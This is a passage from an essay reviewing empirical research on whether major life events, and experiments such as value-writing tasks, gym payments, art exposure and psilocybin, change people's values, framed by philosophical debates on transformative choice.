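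The 2011 study found that security became more important to the migrants. Bardi and colleagues report that the researchers did not attribute this to socialisation, because security is not an especially important value in Finland. The migrants probably felt less safe in a new country. If so, a fixed-goal model can easily explain the change, since they need not have gained a new final end. Someone can want safety all her life and call it very important only when she lacks it, just as people think more about food when they are hungry.

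### Becoming a parent

Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo reported in *Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (2018) that new mothers' priorities shift towards conservation values. Parents often describe this kind of change, but it can be explained in two ways. A new mother may have come to value security and tradition for their own sake, or she may always have wanted to protect the people she loved and now have someone who needs much more protection.

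McHugh (2016), in *Value Change and Well-Being During Pregnancy and Postpartum, In First-Time Mothers*, questioned women during pregnancy and again after the birth. Some values became more important to them and others less so. The women also had fewer opportunities to act on their values after the birth, which was linked to their well-being. A mother who still loves travel but can no longer do it may feel like a different person, even though her values are the same.

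According to PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals*, Caroline Wehner and colleagues found that people's major life goals stayed fairly stable when they became parents. But even before their first child was born, future mothers cared less about improving their status than other women did. Researchers who compared mothers with childless women only after the births could easily have mistaken this selection effect for an effect of motherhood.

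Changes tend to be clearer when surveys ask more specific questions. *Attitudes to work and parenthood*, which uses three waves of a survey of young Swedes, found that people who had children became more positive about parenthood and less positive about work. In an Australian panel, Baxter and colleagues found that after a first birth both men and women were more likely to regard mothering as a woman's most important role. Both studies measure attitudes rather than broad values, and people can adjust their attitudes to justify how they now live. For example, a couple who have agreed that the mother will stay at home have a motive to believe that mothers should stay at home.

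Some attitudes stay the same after a major life event. In *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley followed a New Zealand panel and found no change in attitudes to climate change after a birth. They call parenthood "a transformative experience", and it might be expected to make people worry more about the future.

### How large the changes are

*Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) combined 44 studies with 121,187 participants. The studies covered ten events, including marriage, childbirth, a first job and retirement. They measured self-esteem, life satisfaction, and the Big Five personality traits: emotional stability, agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. None of these is a value, but someone whose outlook had changed completely would probably also answer personality questions differently.

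Bühler and colleagues measured change in standard deviations:

d = (average after the event − average before it) / standard deviation before it

After childbirth, only extraversion changed by a statistically significant amount. It fell slightly (d = −0.098), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The largest effect of any event was a rise in life satisfaction among people who entered a new relationship (d = 0.34), but this estimate came from only 164 people. People who started their first job became more conscientious (d = 0.28).

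Two thirds of the studies had no comparison group. Van Scheppingen (2024), in *The crucial role of comparison groups when studying life events*, warns that some of these changes might have happened without the event. The average size of the effects fell slightly, from 0.101 to 0.088, where Bühler and colleagues could subtract the change in a comparison group. An earlier Australian study, *Personality trait development during the transition to parenthood*, tested the theory that parenthood makes people more mature by comparing 556 new parents with about 1,700 people without children. The parents did not become more agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable than the others.

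Newer research has not overturned these findings. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, applied one method to seven large panels with 196,256 participants. According to Stewart-Williams's summary in *Can Life Events Change Your Personality?*, they found that life events do change personality, but not dramatically.

Such small average changes count against the idea that parenthood replaces most people's core preferences, an idea that Paul's vampire example might suggest. But Paul's argument requires only that some important preferences change, and an average can be small even when many people change a lot.

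### What an average hides

Suppose half of all new parents become much more adventurous and the other half become much more cautious. The average change is zero, although everyone has changed. Researchers can detect this from the correlation between people's scores before and after. If scores are equally spread out both times, and *r* is the correlation, then:

standard deviation of individual changes = √(2 × (1 − *r*))

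The average correlation in the studies that Bühler and colleagues combined was 0.64, which gives a spread of individual changes of √0.72, or about 0.85. This is more than eight times the average change in extraversion after a birth. If individual changes followed a bell curve with this spread, about 45 per cent of new parents would score higher on extraversion after the birth, even though the average fell.

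Part of this spread is noise, because people answer differently when they are tired or read a question another way. If noise accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores, it would account for 0.40 of the 0.72, leaving real changes with a standard deviation of √0.32, or about 0.57. On these assumptions, about 8 per cent of new parents would really change by more than one standard deviation in either direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the top or bottom sixth. Some of them would have changed as much without a child.

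Changes among the police trainees may have cancelled out. On average, security became only slightly more important to them. But the correlation between their first and second ratings of it was just 0.12, so the trainees who cared most about security at the start were not generally those who cared most nine months later. Bardi and colleagues point out that the job protects the public but endangers the officer, so it could have pushed different trainees in opposite directions. With so few trainees, the evidence for this is only suggestive.

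Researchers cannot yet tell a prospective parent how she will change. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* reviewed 23 studies with 82,374 participants and concluded that nobody has identified a set of variables that reliably explains why people react differently to the same event. Some studies offer clues about particular attitudes. *Parenthood linked to shifts in gender ideology, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that women tended to adopt more traditional views of gender after a birth. This was especially true if their husbands already held such views and earned more of the family's income, both of which a woman can find out in advance.

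The figures are still of some use to her. Pettigrew's model requires a probability for each set of values she might come to have, and the panels suggest that her broad personality will most likely stay much the same, with a small chance of a large change. Paul's argument leaves her with no estimate. But Moss's warning about reference classes is especially relevant here, because most people in these studies who had a child presumably wanted one, and some had already arranged their goals around a family. Their stability is reassuring to a woman who resembles them, but it is much weaker evidence for someone who regards being childless as part of who she is, since few such people appear among the parents.

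### Broad values and particular attachments

Schwartz's questionnaires can miss the changes that interest Paul and Callard. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines values as broad goals that apply across situations, so a particular person, such as one's daughter, doesn't count as a value. Caring about a child and caring about a friend both count as benevolence, so a friend of Pettigrew's who became a parent, and came to care less about him and more about the child, could have the same score as before. The score also has little room to rise, because people usually already rate benevolence as the most important of the ten values.

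The same problem would arise with the gardener. Her love of gardening might slightly raise her score for self-direction or universalism, or it might not change her scores at all. Jane could learn to love symphonies and Callard could fall in love with classics, each gaining a final end, without either of them ranking the ten values differently. A person's scores can also change, as the Ingrian Finns' did, without her gaining a final end.

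Some surveys use narrower items. Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed a German panel that asks people how important having children is to them. They classify this as a conservation value, along with having a happy partnership. A new father who gives it a higher rating therefore appears to have moved towards security and tradition, when he may only have grown fond of being a father. His answers to the question about children would be more informative than the combined score.

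A panel could also ask everyone each year how much they care about gardening, music or the country they live in, and whether they would mind losing it if they could get the same benefits elsewhere. This would come close to Kubala's test for whether someone values a thing as an end. Few people would come to love any one activity during the study, so the researchers would have to ask about many. The method would not fully work for having a child, because a before-and-after comparison needs the same question both times, and researchers can't ask people how much they care about a child who doesn't exist yet.

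## Surveys and judgement studies of life-changing choices

Researchers who follow people through a birth or a move can measure how much those people's values change, but they seldom ask whether people expected the change or how they made the decision. Other psychologists and philosophers have asked about both directly.

### Predicting how one will change

In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, how much they would change over the next ten, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on. This belief also led people to pay too much for future chances to enjoy things they currently liked.

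If people do underestimate how much they will change, fewer of them opt, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, than one might think. Someone who wrongly expects to stay the same is drifting, however carefully she decides. She would also misuse Pettigrew's model by assigning too high a probability to keeping her present values.

However, the gap between how much change people report and how much they predict has other possible explanations. Jarrett (2013) objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the finding relies on people's memories of their earlier selves instead of measurements of actual change. People who exaggerate how much they have changed would produce the same gap as people who underestimate how much they will change.

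The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which David Berreby reported for the website Big Think. Suppose that, over ten years, a woman has a 40 per cent chance of changing her favourite food, and the same chance for her favourite music, hobby, friend and holiday. Her best prediction about each one is that it will stay the same. But she should expect 5 × 0.4 = 2 changes, and if the five are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. She could therefore reasonably predict no change for each of the five and still report two changes ten years later. According to Berreby, only the study of personality change asked comparable questions about past and future. Ellenberg's objection does not apply to that study, though Jarrett's still does.

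Later research suggests that people do expect to change. Oleg Urminsky of Chicago Booth reports that he, Daniel Bartels and Sarah Molouki asked people about this. People remembered changing for better and for worse, but expected their future changes to be mostly improvements. People who expect to improve may still overlook the changes that most concern Paul. Someone who predicts that she will be a better person in ten years presumably means better by her present standards, and she can expect a great deal of such improvement without expecting to acquire any new final ends.

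### How people say they decided

Shahar Hechtlinger, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, studies how people make what she calls transformative life decisions. According to EurekAlert!, she and her colleagues describe these decisions using five features: conflicting considerations, a change in the self, uncertainty about what experiencing the outcome will be like, irreversibility, and risk.

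The researchers looked for people's methods in books, blogs and news articles. In *Shahar Hechtlinger*, a podcast interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Hechtlinger describes how Jeff Bezos decided to leave a steady job and start an internet company. He imagined himself at 80 and asked whether he would regret having tried. A person who uses this method doesn't go ahead if she would regret trying. Otherwise, she asks whether she would regret not trying, and goes ahead if she would. The method is quick and doesn't require assigning utilities, but it assumes that her values at 80 will be the same whichever option she chooses. Bezos might have come to value different things as a founder than he would have as a lifelong employee. Another method, which Hechtlinger calls testing the waters, closely resembles Ullmann-Margalit's small, reversible steps.

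Hechtlinger and her colleagues then asked about 1,000 people in the UK to report big decisions they had made in the past two years. The most common decisions concerned family, relationships, moving and work. Becoming a parent, philosophers' favourite example, was less common, partly because the sample included older adults. Camilleri (2023), in *An investigation of big life decisions*, likewise found great variety and sorted such decisions into 58 types. He also had 658 people describe their ten biggest past and future decisions.

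Most of the people in the UK survey said they had used simple strategies, often ones that involve no trade-offs. For example, someone choosing a country might rule out every country far from her family, then every remaining one without good jobs. But when Hechtlinger asked how someone else should make the same decision, most people recommended weighing the considerations against each other. *How people make the most important decisions in their lives* (Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze, 2025) reports five studies from the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. People relied mainly on simple strategies in all five countries, but the gap between what they did and what they recommended appeared only in the Western ones.

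Ullmann-Margalit had heard that people are less careful about big decisions than about ordinary ones. These surveys don't confirm that, because a person can think for months about a single consideration. They do support Paul's claim that her argument addresses a cultural ideal of good decision-making. However, Western respondents recommended weighing everything up, while Paul's ideal is to imagine each life from the inside.

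People who used simple strategies were as satisfied with the results as people who deliberated in complex ways. This is weak evidence that the strategies work equally well, because people chose their own strategies and may have used simple ones for easier decisions. Hechtlinger also says that neither group regretted much, and speculates that people rationalise choices they cannot undo.

### How much it matters what parenthood is like

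Paul's argument applies only if people care a good deal about what their new life would be like to live. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, accept that nobody can know this in advance but argue that it often makes no difference. They imagine a woman who gives her partner's wishes 40 per cent of the weight in deciding whether to have a child, money 35 per cent, and what parenthood is like 25 per cent. Each consideration scores between 0 and 1 for each option. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither side, so before she considers the unknown part the totals are:

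Child: 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

Childless: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

Even if the unknown part counts entirely against parenthood, childlessness rises by only 0.25, to 0.425, so she can rationally have the child without knowing what parenthood will be like.

To find out what weights people actually use, Reuter and Messerli asked 53 childless people online how they would decide whether to become a parent. Each person rated the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, later put the same question to 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. The average ratings were:

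| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with one's partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Whether it fits one's goals in life | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| Imagining what it will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to become a different person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

Reuter and Messerli divided each rating by the sum of that person's six ratings, and found that what parenthood feels like had an average weight of 17 per cent. They assumed that each of the other five considerations counts wholly for or wholly against having a child, which gives 32 possible combinations. On average, in about 65 per cent of these, the result would be the same whatever parenthood turned out to feel like. They conclude that people are likely to make such decisions rationally, but admit that they did not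 measure how many people do.

The 17 per cent is less informative than it looks. Anyone who rates all six considerations equally gives each about 17 per cent of the weight. Reuter and Messerli count what parenthood is like as central only if it has at least half the weight. To meet this threshold, a person who rated it 10 would have to rate the other five at 2 or less on average. Very few people would do this, however much they cared about what parenthood would be like.

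The example also works only because no score can go above 1, but Paul thinks life as a parent could be far better or worse than anything the person has known. If the unknown part could score 2 in favour of childlessness, it would add 0.5, and childlessness would win by 0.675 to 0.575.

Chituc and colleagues, who include Paul, offer another explanation of the ratings, which is that people tend to give little weight to things they find hard to evaluate. A novice buying a diamond may ignore its clarity because he cannot judge it, even though he would care about clarity if he could. To test this, Chituc and colleagues asked their 100 participants to imagine visiting a possible future as a parent for 24 hours and returning with vivid memories. Seventy-six said they would go, and 91 per cent of those would pay for it. The median price was $150, but a few very high answers raised the mean to $137,450.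 Among people who wanted children but were unsure about it, 96 per cent would go, compared with 47 per cent of those who were certain they did not want any.

This is good evidence that many people want to know what parenthood is like, and the difference between the groups suggests that the appeal of time travel doesn't fully explain their interest. It doesn't show how much the knowledge would affect their decisions. The visit might also change the preferences they use to judge the choice, since someone who spent a day loving a particular child could come home with a parent's preferences.

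### Gut feeling and the true self

In *Deciding to be authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) investigated when people think a decision should rest on intuition. In one experiment, 654 people in the US each imagined a decision in one of twelve areas. In the romance version, they felt in their gut that Alex was a better fit than Taylor, but a list of criteria they then drew up with a relationship counsellor scored Alex as a 35 per cent match and Taylor as 65 per cent. People thought intuition more appropriate for romance than for investment. Across all areas, they reported relying on intuition more (4.69 out of 7) than they thought they should (4.25), which resembles the gap Hechtlinger found.

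Another experiment ruled out the possibility that people favour intuition only because they expect it to find the better option. In it, 631 people compared two women, each of whom had a gut feeling that agreed with her careful analysis. One woman acted on her gut feeling and the other on her analysis. Participants judged that the first had decided more authentically when the choice was about romance, but they saw no reliable difference when it was about investment.

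Oktar and Lombrozo then told 177 people about a man called Alex who faces an important decision of an unspecified kind. Half read that he thinks it extremely important for the decision to reflect his true self, and the other half read that he thinks this doesn't matter. On a seven-point scale, the first group supported relying on intuition 1.36 points more than the second group did. They supported following an expert's recommendation 1.50 points less, and following an AI's 1.70 points less. In a further experiment with 526 people, Oktar and Lombrozo found effects in the same directions when Alex's decision was about romance, charity or investment.

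These results suggest that many people would share Paul's unease about Sally and Anne, who let statistics decide whether they should have children. But Alex's wish to be authentic does not make an expert's forecast less accurate, so the unease does not show that deferring to the forecast is irrational. Participants also linked authenticity to gut feeling, whereas Paul requires people to imagine each life carefully and accurately, which someone who follows her gut may not have done.

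### Unfamiliar options and unfamiliar selves

*Models of Transformative Decision-Making* (Zimmerman and Ullman, 2020) proposes a model of how a person could rationally decide to try something new. The model is hierarchical, meaning it uses what she knows about individual things to learn about the kinds they belong to. Suppose she has tried ten fruits and rated all of them between 5 and 7. She can expect to rate an eleventh at about 6, even if she has no idea what it tastes like. If she has also tried ten cheeses and rated them anywhere from 1 to 10, deciding whether to try an eleventh cheese is harder, though its expected rating may be the same. She may also like novelty, which gives her a reason to try either.

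Such a model explains why some decisions about new things are harder than others, whereas Paul's argument seems to make them all impossible. It is less helpful with parenthood, because babysitting, owning a dog and starting a demanding job are all somewhat like having a child, and a person has to decide which is most similar before she can learn much from them.

Zimmerman and Ullman model decisions that would change the person making them as choices between different selves, and they used evidence about people's judgements to refine the model. In the refined version, present and future utilities count differently, and how different the new self would be from the present one matters separately from how happy the new self would be. This fits the woman in Paul's example who would rather remain child-free than become a happier person with other values. The model describes what such a woman does,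 but it doesn't show whether she is right to count that difference against becoming a new self.

### Which changes make someone a different person

How much people think a change would disrupt their identity depends on more than its size. Molouki and Bartels (2017) ran five studies in which people imagined changes to themselves. Participants answered on a sliding scale from "I will really be myself" to "I will not at all be myself", according to a talk by Molouki (2015). They thought that improvements would disrupt their identity less than changes for the worse or changes of unknown direction. Changes that matched their expectations and desires also seemed less disruptive. Molouki, Chen and colleagues, in *How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity*, suggest that people have theories of their own development, and feel that a change threatens their identity when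 it contradicts those theories.

This explains why Parfit's young Russian asks his wife to regard him as someone else if he loses his ideals, while Jane would hardly say that of herself if she came to love symphonies. Both would have new values, but only Jane wants the new ones. This difference also complicates Ullmann-Margalit's contrast between Old Person and New Person, since how sharp the break seems will depend partly on whether Old Person welcomes it.

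Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to the selves one is more closely connected to. Someone who judged closeness by how much each future self felt like her would favour the selves she already approved of. Her present values would then count twice, once through her present utilities and again through the weights.

Molouki let participants interpret "improvement" however made sense to them. This was sensible, because people disagree about what makes a person better. But it means we can learn little from the studies about changes in a person's standard of improvement, such as coming to admire a life one used to find contemptible.

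### Regret, satisfaction and a changed standard

Some parents regret having children, so becoming a parent does not always give people preferences that suit parenthood. According to Science in Poland's *As many as 13 percent of Polish parents regret having children*, researchers asked two groups of Polish parents whether they would make the same decision if they could go back in time. In the first group, 13.6 per cent said they regretted being parents, as did 10.7 per cent in the second. Piotrowski, Mikolajczak and Roskam (2023), in *I should not have had a child*, estimate that up to 5 to 14 per cent of parents in developed countries feel this way.

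Unlike Paul's vampires, who all recommend their new life, some parents regret having children. A prospective parent can learn something from which parents do. In the Polish surveys, regret was more common among people who had had a traumatic childhood, were raising a child alone or had money problems. Regretful parents also had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, which could be causes or effects of the regret.

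The true figures could be higher, because a parent may find it painful to admit regret. On the *Parental Regret Scale*, for example, parents rate how strongly they agree that having a child was a bad decision. A mother who thinks her life has gone badly may still reject this statement, because she loves her son and agreeing would feel like wishing him away.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, identifies a related problem with what contented parents say. Parents can reasonably be glad that their children exist even if their own lives are worse as a result, and they may mistake this gladness for evidence that having children was good for them. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives. That is fair when the question is how their lives are going now, but it doesn't settle whether they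 chose well by the standards they had when they chose.

A small calculation shows why satisfaction is weak evidence about that further question. Suppose that half of all parents chose well by their original standards and half chose badly. Because parenthood changes what people value, 90 per cent of the first group are satisfied, but so are 80 per cent of the second. The probability that a satisfied parent chose well is then:

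0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

This is barely above the initial 0.5. For a parent who regrets the choice, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.33. Regret is more informative because the new preferences usually make it less likely. The same reasoning applies to the satisfied people in Hechtlinger's surveys, to the extent that their decisions changed what they wanted.

Researchers could reduce the problem by asking people beforehand what they hope for and fear, then comparing the outcome with those answers. They would also need to know what evidence people had when they chose, since a good decision can turn out badly. Two women may both report on a questionnaire that they are happy and had a child because it suited their goals, even if one first talked to parents in similar circumstances and the other decided on impulse and thought of the reason later. Vignettes avoid faulty memory,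 but people imagining a choice don't face a deadline or the risk of disappointing a partner. Reuter and Messerli point out that people's stated preferences about family planning have matched their behaviour fairly well, but know of no test of this for transformative choices.

To judge whether the man who feared becoming a boring father chose rationally, a researcher would have to decide whether to use his preferences from before the birth or from after it. Even a complete record, with interviews from both times, would not show which set to use.

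## Experiments that try to change what people value

Police trainees already had the values of police officers when they joined, so a panel study of them cannot show what the job would do to someone who never wanted it. An experiment could show this if researchers tossed a coin for each of a thousand people and sent everyone who got heads to the police academy. The two groups would differ at the start only by chance, even in traits nobody thought to measure. If their values differed a year later by more than chance could explain, the job must have caused the difference.

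Experimenters cannot assign people to become parents or emigrate, so they have tested smaller interventions, such as writing exercises, payments for going to the gym, pictures and a drug. They have also measured different outcomes, which are easy to confuse. For example, a person may go to more concerts without enjoying them, or enjoy them but be happy to swap them for anything equally pleasant. She will mind the swap if music has become a final end for her.

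### Exercises that raise a value's rating

In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) tried to get undergraduates to value benevolence more. Half of the 142 participants spent about 30 minutes on four tasks. They read evidence that caring about others has benefits and that people are kinder than most of us assume. They then ticked off kind things they had done, described a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. The other half did similar tasks about personality.

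*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reports that the target values became more important to the 36 students in the first experiment, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the second, students became more likely to help others, by 0.64 standard deviations. In the third, with 58 students, the target values were still 0.43 standard deviations more important four weeks later.

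Someone who has just argued in writing that benevolence matters may feel obliged to rate it highly. The four-week result makes this explanation less likely, although students may still remember what they wrote. A more basic limitation is that these students, like most people, already cared about kindness, so the exercise probably strengthened an existing end rather than giving them a new one.

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles. The changes were small to medium on average, most participants were undergraduates, and journals may have published successes more readily than failures. Seven of the experiments did not measure values beforehand. Only Arieli's four-week study and one by Hirose checked whether the change lasted. Hirose asked people to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Many ratings rose immediately, but after three months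 only those for protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still higher. Russo and colleagues suspect that political rhetoric in Japan at the time helped sustain the last two increases.

Some value ratings change suspiciously easily. Ye and Ng showed students in China ten pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. Among students comfortable in both cultures, the Western pictures raised ratings of openness to change and self-enhancement by 0.40 standard deviations, and the Chinese pictures raised ratings of conservation and self-transcendence by 0.43. These effects are as large as the one Arieli and colleagues found after four weeks, but it is hard to believe that ten pictures gave anyone a new final end. The pictures probably brought some of the students' existing values to mind just before they filled in the questionnaire. Russo and colleagues distinguish making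 a value easier to call to mind from making it more important, but we cannot tell the two apart using a rating taken immediately afterwards.

An experiment by Döring and Hillbrink is closer to how people pick up an ideal in ordinary life. They showed 82 teenagers scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up his possessions and travels to Alaska, while 72 others did a puzzle. Universalism rose and conservation fell among those who saw the film. Many of Callard's aspirants also begin by admiring someone. But the second questionnaire came only a week after the first, so the changes may not have lasted.

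Hontoy and Joussemet (2026) tested a longer programme, five weekly sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people work out what matters to them and act on it. They offered the sessions to some university students in Montreal and put others on a waiting list. In one exercise, students imagined their eightieth birthday and what family and friends would say about them. Nobody told them which values to hold. Before and after the programme, the researchers asked all 137 participants to rate life goals from 1 to 7.

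The average score for goals about money, image and recognition fell from 3.12 to 3.01 among students offered the therapy, and rose from 3.18 to 3.25 among those on the waiting list. The 0.18-point difference between these changes is small but statistically significant. Scores for goals about relationships, personal growth and community did not change significantly. They started at 6.19 in the therapy group, so they had little room to rise.

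This trial provides weaker evidence than its design suggests. About a third of the therapy group did not return the second questionnaire, compared with about a tenth of the waiting list, and students who attended more sessions did not change more. The second questionnaire also went out as soon as the sessions ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. If it did, the students had become less attached to some old aims by thinking about other aims they already had, much as Ben-Menahem's disillusioned communists did.

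*What the World Needs Now* describes an experiment that measured behaviour as well as attitudes. In it, 116 adolescents and young adults watched an uplifting video, did kind things for others and reflected on how these acts related to their values. The paper reports an increase in helpful behaviour that was still present a month later. This is better evidence of a change in values than a rating alone, but someone who always wanted to be kind could behave the same way once given ideas and encouragement.

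### Rewards for something one does not yet enjoy

Jane, the music student in Callard's example, promises herself chocolate for listening a little longer. The economists Charness and Gneezy (2009) tested a similar use of rewards in *Incentives to Exercise*. They paid students to go to the gym, then used its entry records to see whether the students kept going after the payments stopped.

Their first study, at the University of Chicago, had three groups of 40. Everyone received a leaflet on the benefits of exercise. One group was offered nothing more, another earned $25 for going to the gym once in a week, and the third earned the same $25 plus $100 for going eight times in the next four weeks. In the second study, at the University of California, San Diego, all three groups could earn $175, so any difference between them could not be due to some having more money. One group had to visit the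 gym eight times in a month, one had to visit once, and one did not have to visit. Of the 168 students who signed up, 156 finished.

The table gives average visits per week before the intervention and after it ended. Charness and Gneezy counted people as regulars if they had been going at least once a week.

| | No visits required | One visit required | Eight visits required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, not regulars | 0.06 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.10 → 1.09 |
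| Chicago, regulars | 1.84 → 1.77 | 1.87 → 1.83 | 1.64 → 1.57 |
| San Diego, not regulars | 0.25 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 1.41 |
| San Diego, regulars | 2.43 → 2.68 | 2.05 → 2.49 | 1.90 → 1.71 |

Among students who had rarely gone before, requiring eight visits raised later attendance by about one visit a week, relative to the change in the control group. Attendance did not decline significantly during the follow-up, which lasted 7 weeks in Chicago and 13 in San Diego. Requiring a single visit had little effect, so the students needed more than an introduction to the building. Only about half of the newcomers who had to go eight times became regulars.

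Charness and Gneezy explain the result by habit, arguing that past exercise makes present exercise more rewarding, as with music in Stigler and Becker's model. Charness and Gneezy measured attendance, weight, waist size and pulse, but not whether anyone had come to enjoy the gym. In San Diego, 84 per cent of the students had said at the start that they wanted to exercise more. The payments may only have helped them do what they already wanted, which a fixed-goal model can easily represent.

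Payments sometimes work less well than this. Stehr and Sydnor report a trial with 690 new gym members, some of whom could earn $30, $60 or an item worth $30 by going nine times in their first six weeks. The rewards had only small effects on attendance during those weeks. The $30 reward came to about $3.30 a visit, compared with $12.50 a visit in the Chicago study, which required eight visits in a month. Charness and Gneezy also mention a lottery that got patients to take their medicine more reliably, but they went back to their old behaviour when it ended, perhaps because taking a pill, unlike exercise, does not become more enjoyable with practice.

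A reward can also weaken an existing interest. In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. Later, when the children could use the pens in free play with no reward on offer, those who had been promised a certificate drew less than the others. A common explanation is that they had come to think of drawing as something you do for a prize.

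The two findings are compatible, because the children started with an interest that the certificate could weaken, while most of the students had hardly been to the gym. There may have been a similar harm in San Diego among students who already went regularly. The 11 regulars who had to make eight visits went slightly less often afterwards, while regulars in the other groups went more often. With so few people, though, the difference could easily be chance.

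At the start, the chocolate probably does Jane no harm, since she is more like the students who never went to the gym than the children who loved to draw. The risk grows as she begins to enjoy music, because the chocolate may lead her to conclude that she is listening only for the reward. She should keep the bribes going long enough to hear a good deal of music, and drop them once she notices that she sometimes forgets to take the chocolate.

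Callard would add that Jane thinks of the chocolate as a stand-in for something better, whereas the children had no reason to see the certificate that way. This difference may protect Jane, but neither experiment tested it or looked at rewards that people give themselves. Steady attendance at concerts wouldn't prove that the bribes had worked as she hoped, because the gym students also attended steadily and some of them may have disliked every visit.

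### Growing used to a picture or learning to see it

Bill, another of Callard's learners, listens to one piece of music every night before bed. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, even when they only look or listen. If this is all that happens to Bill, his eventual love of the piece is poor evidence that it deserved his attention, since he might have come to love an advertising jingle the same way.

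The psychologist James Cutting tested how exposure affects taste in art in a 2003 study of Impressionist paintings. As Gizmodo describes it, students may at first have preferred the famous pictures, but their preferences shifted towards obscure ones by the same artists after they saw those more often. This suggests that famous paintings are popular partly because people see them often. But all of the paintings were by admired artists, so the students might have grown used to the obscure ones, or they might have needed several looks to notice what was good about them.

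Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tried to separate these possibilities by including art they considered bad. They repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work critics mock as kitsch, and by the English Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais. The students came to like the Millais paintings more and the Kinkades less. Matthew Kieran, who helped lead the study, concludes in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that quality matters as well as familiarity.

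If familiarity alone made people like pictures, they would have come to like the Kinkades more too. The result supports the idea that people can learn something about a painting by looking at it again. It also fits Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, on which people discover through practice what is worth enjoying.

However, one painter cannot represent all bad art. Kinkade's pictures may share some other feature that makes them dull on a tenth viewing, such as being easy to take in at a glance. Meskin and colleagues also say that they first considered some other paintings they thought were bad, but dropped them because the paintings "grew on us". They reasoned that they would have come to like really bad paintings less, but that was what the experiment was meant to test. The result is not circular, because critics had condemned Kinkade independently, but an experiment that kept the other paintings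 might have turned out differently.

Bill can still draw a practical test from these studies. Liking that grows without praise and survives many hearings is better evidence that something is worth valuing than liking that depends on company or novelty. A cult recruit can seldom apply this test, because other members constantly reward his growing enthusiasm. The test can also be wrong, because a prison guard who comes to enjoy humiliating inmates may go on enjoying it for years.

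These experiments measured how much people liked paintings. A student who now prefers a Millais to a Kinkade has slightly different taste, but she may not care whether either painting survives, or make even a small effort to see one. Exposure may be a first step towards caring about art for its own sake, but the studies ended too soon for anyone to have developed that concern.

### Psilocybin and religious faith

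Of the treatments tested in these experiments, psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, comes closest to a pill that changes what someone loves overnight. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave it to volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen but took part in religious or spiritual activities. In another session the volunteers took methylphenidate, a stimulant sold as Ritalin. Many ranked the psilocybin session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives.

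A later Johns Hopkins trial compared high and low doses, combined with meditation and other spiritual practices. Six months later, people who had taken the high dose reported larger gains in gratitude, forgiveness, religious faith and a sense of purpose. People who knew the participants also noticed changes, which makes it less likely that the participants were only describing themselves differently. The changes also depended on how much participants meditated and what happened during the session, so the drug alone does not explain them.

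The stimulant and the low dose were meant to keep participants from knowing what they had taken. This is called *blinding*, and it matters because people who expect a drug to transform them may report that it did. Blinding is very hard with a strong hallucinogen, since most people can tell whether they have had one. Random assignment still ensures that the groups start out alike, but it doesn't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of expectation.

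In *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy*, Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues (2025) gave psilocybin to clergy from several religions who had never taken a psychedelic, and compared them with others still waiting for it. They did not attempt blinding. One participant, Rabbi Julie Danan, told Religion News Service that she had been "the kid who never even smoked pot" (*After a decade of controversy, clergy psychedelic study is published*).

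Six months after two psilocybin sessions, the clergy reported positive changes in their religious practices, their attitudes to their faith and their effectiveness as leaders (Hedrih, 2025, *Religious leaders become more effective after two supported psilocybin sessions*). According to Neuroscience News' *Psilocybin Elevates Spiritual Awareness*, 96 per cent ranked at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives.

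The trial was small. Nautilus' *Clergy Blown Away by Psilocybin* reports 33 participants, while Ynet's *What happens when religious leaders have a bad trip* reports 24. The researchers followed participants for 16 months, but the clergy on the waiting list received psilocybin after the six-month comparison, so the later results have no untreated group for comparison. Clergy who volunteer to take a hallucinogen are also unlikely to be typical. Ynet mentions ethical disputes that helped delay publication.

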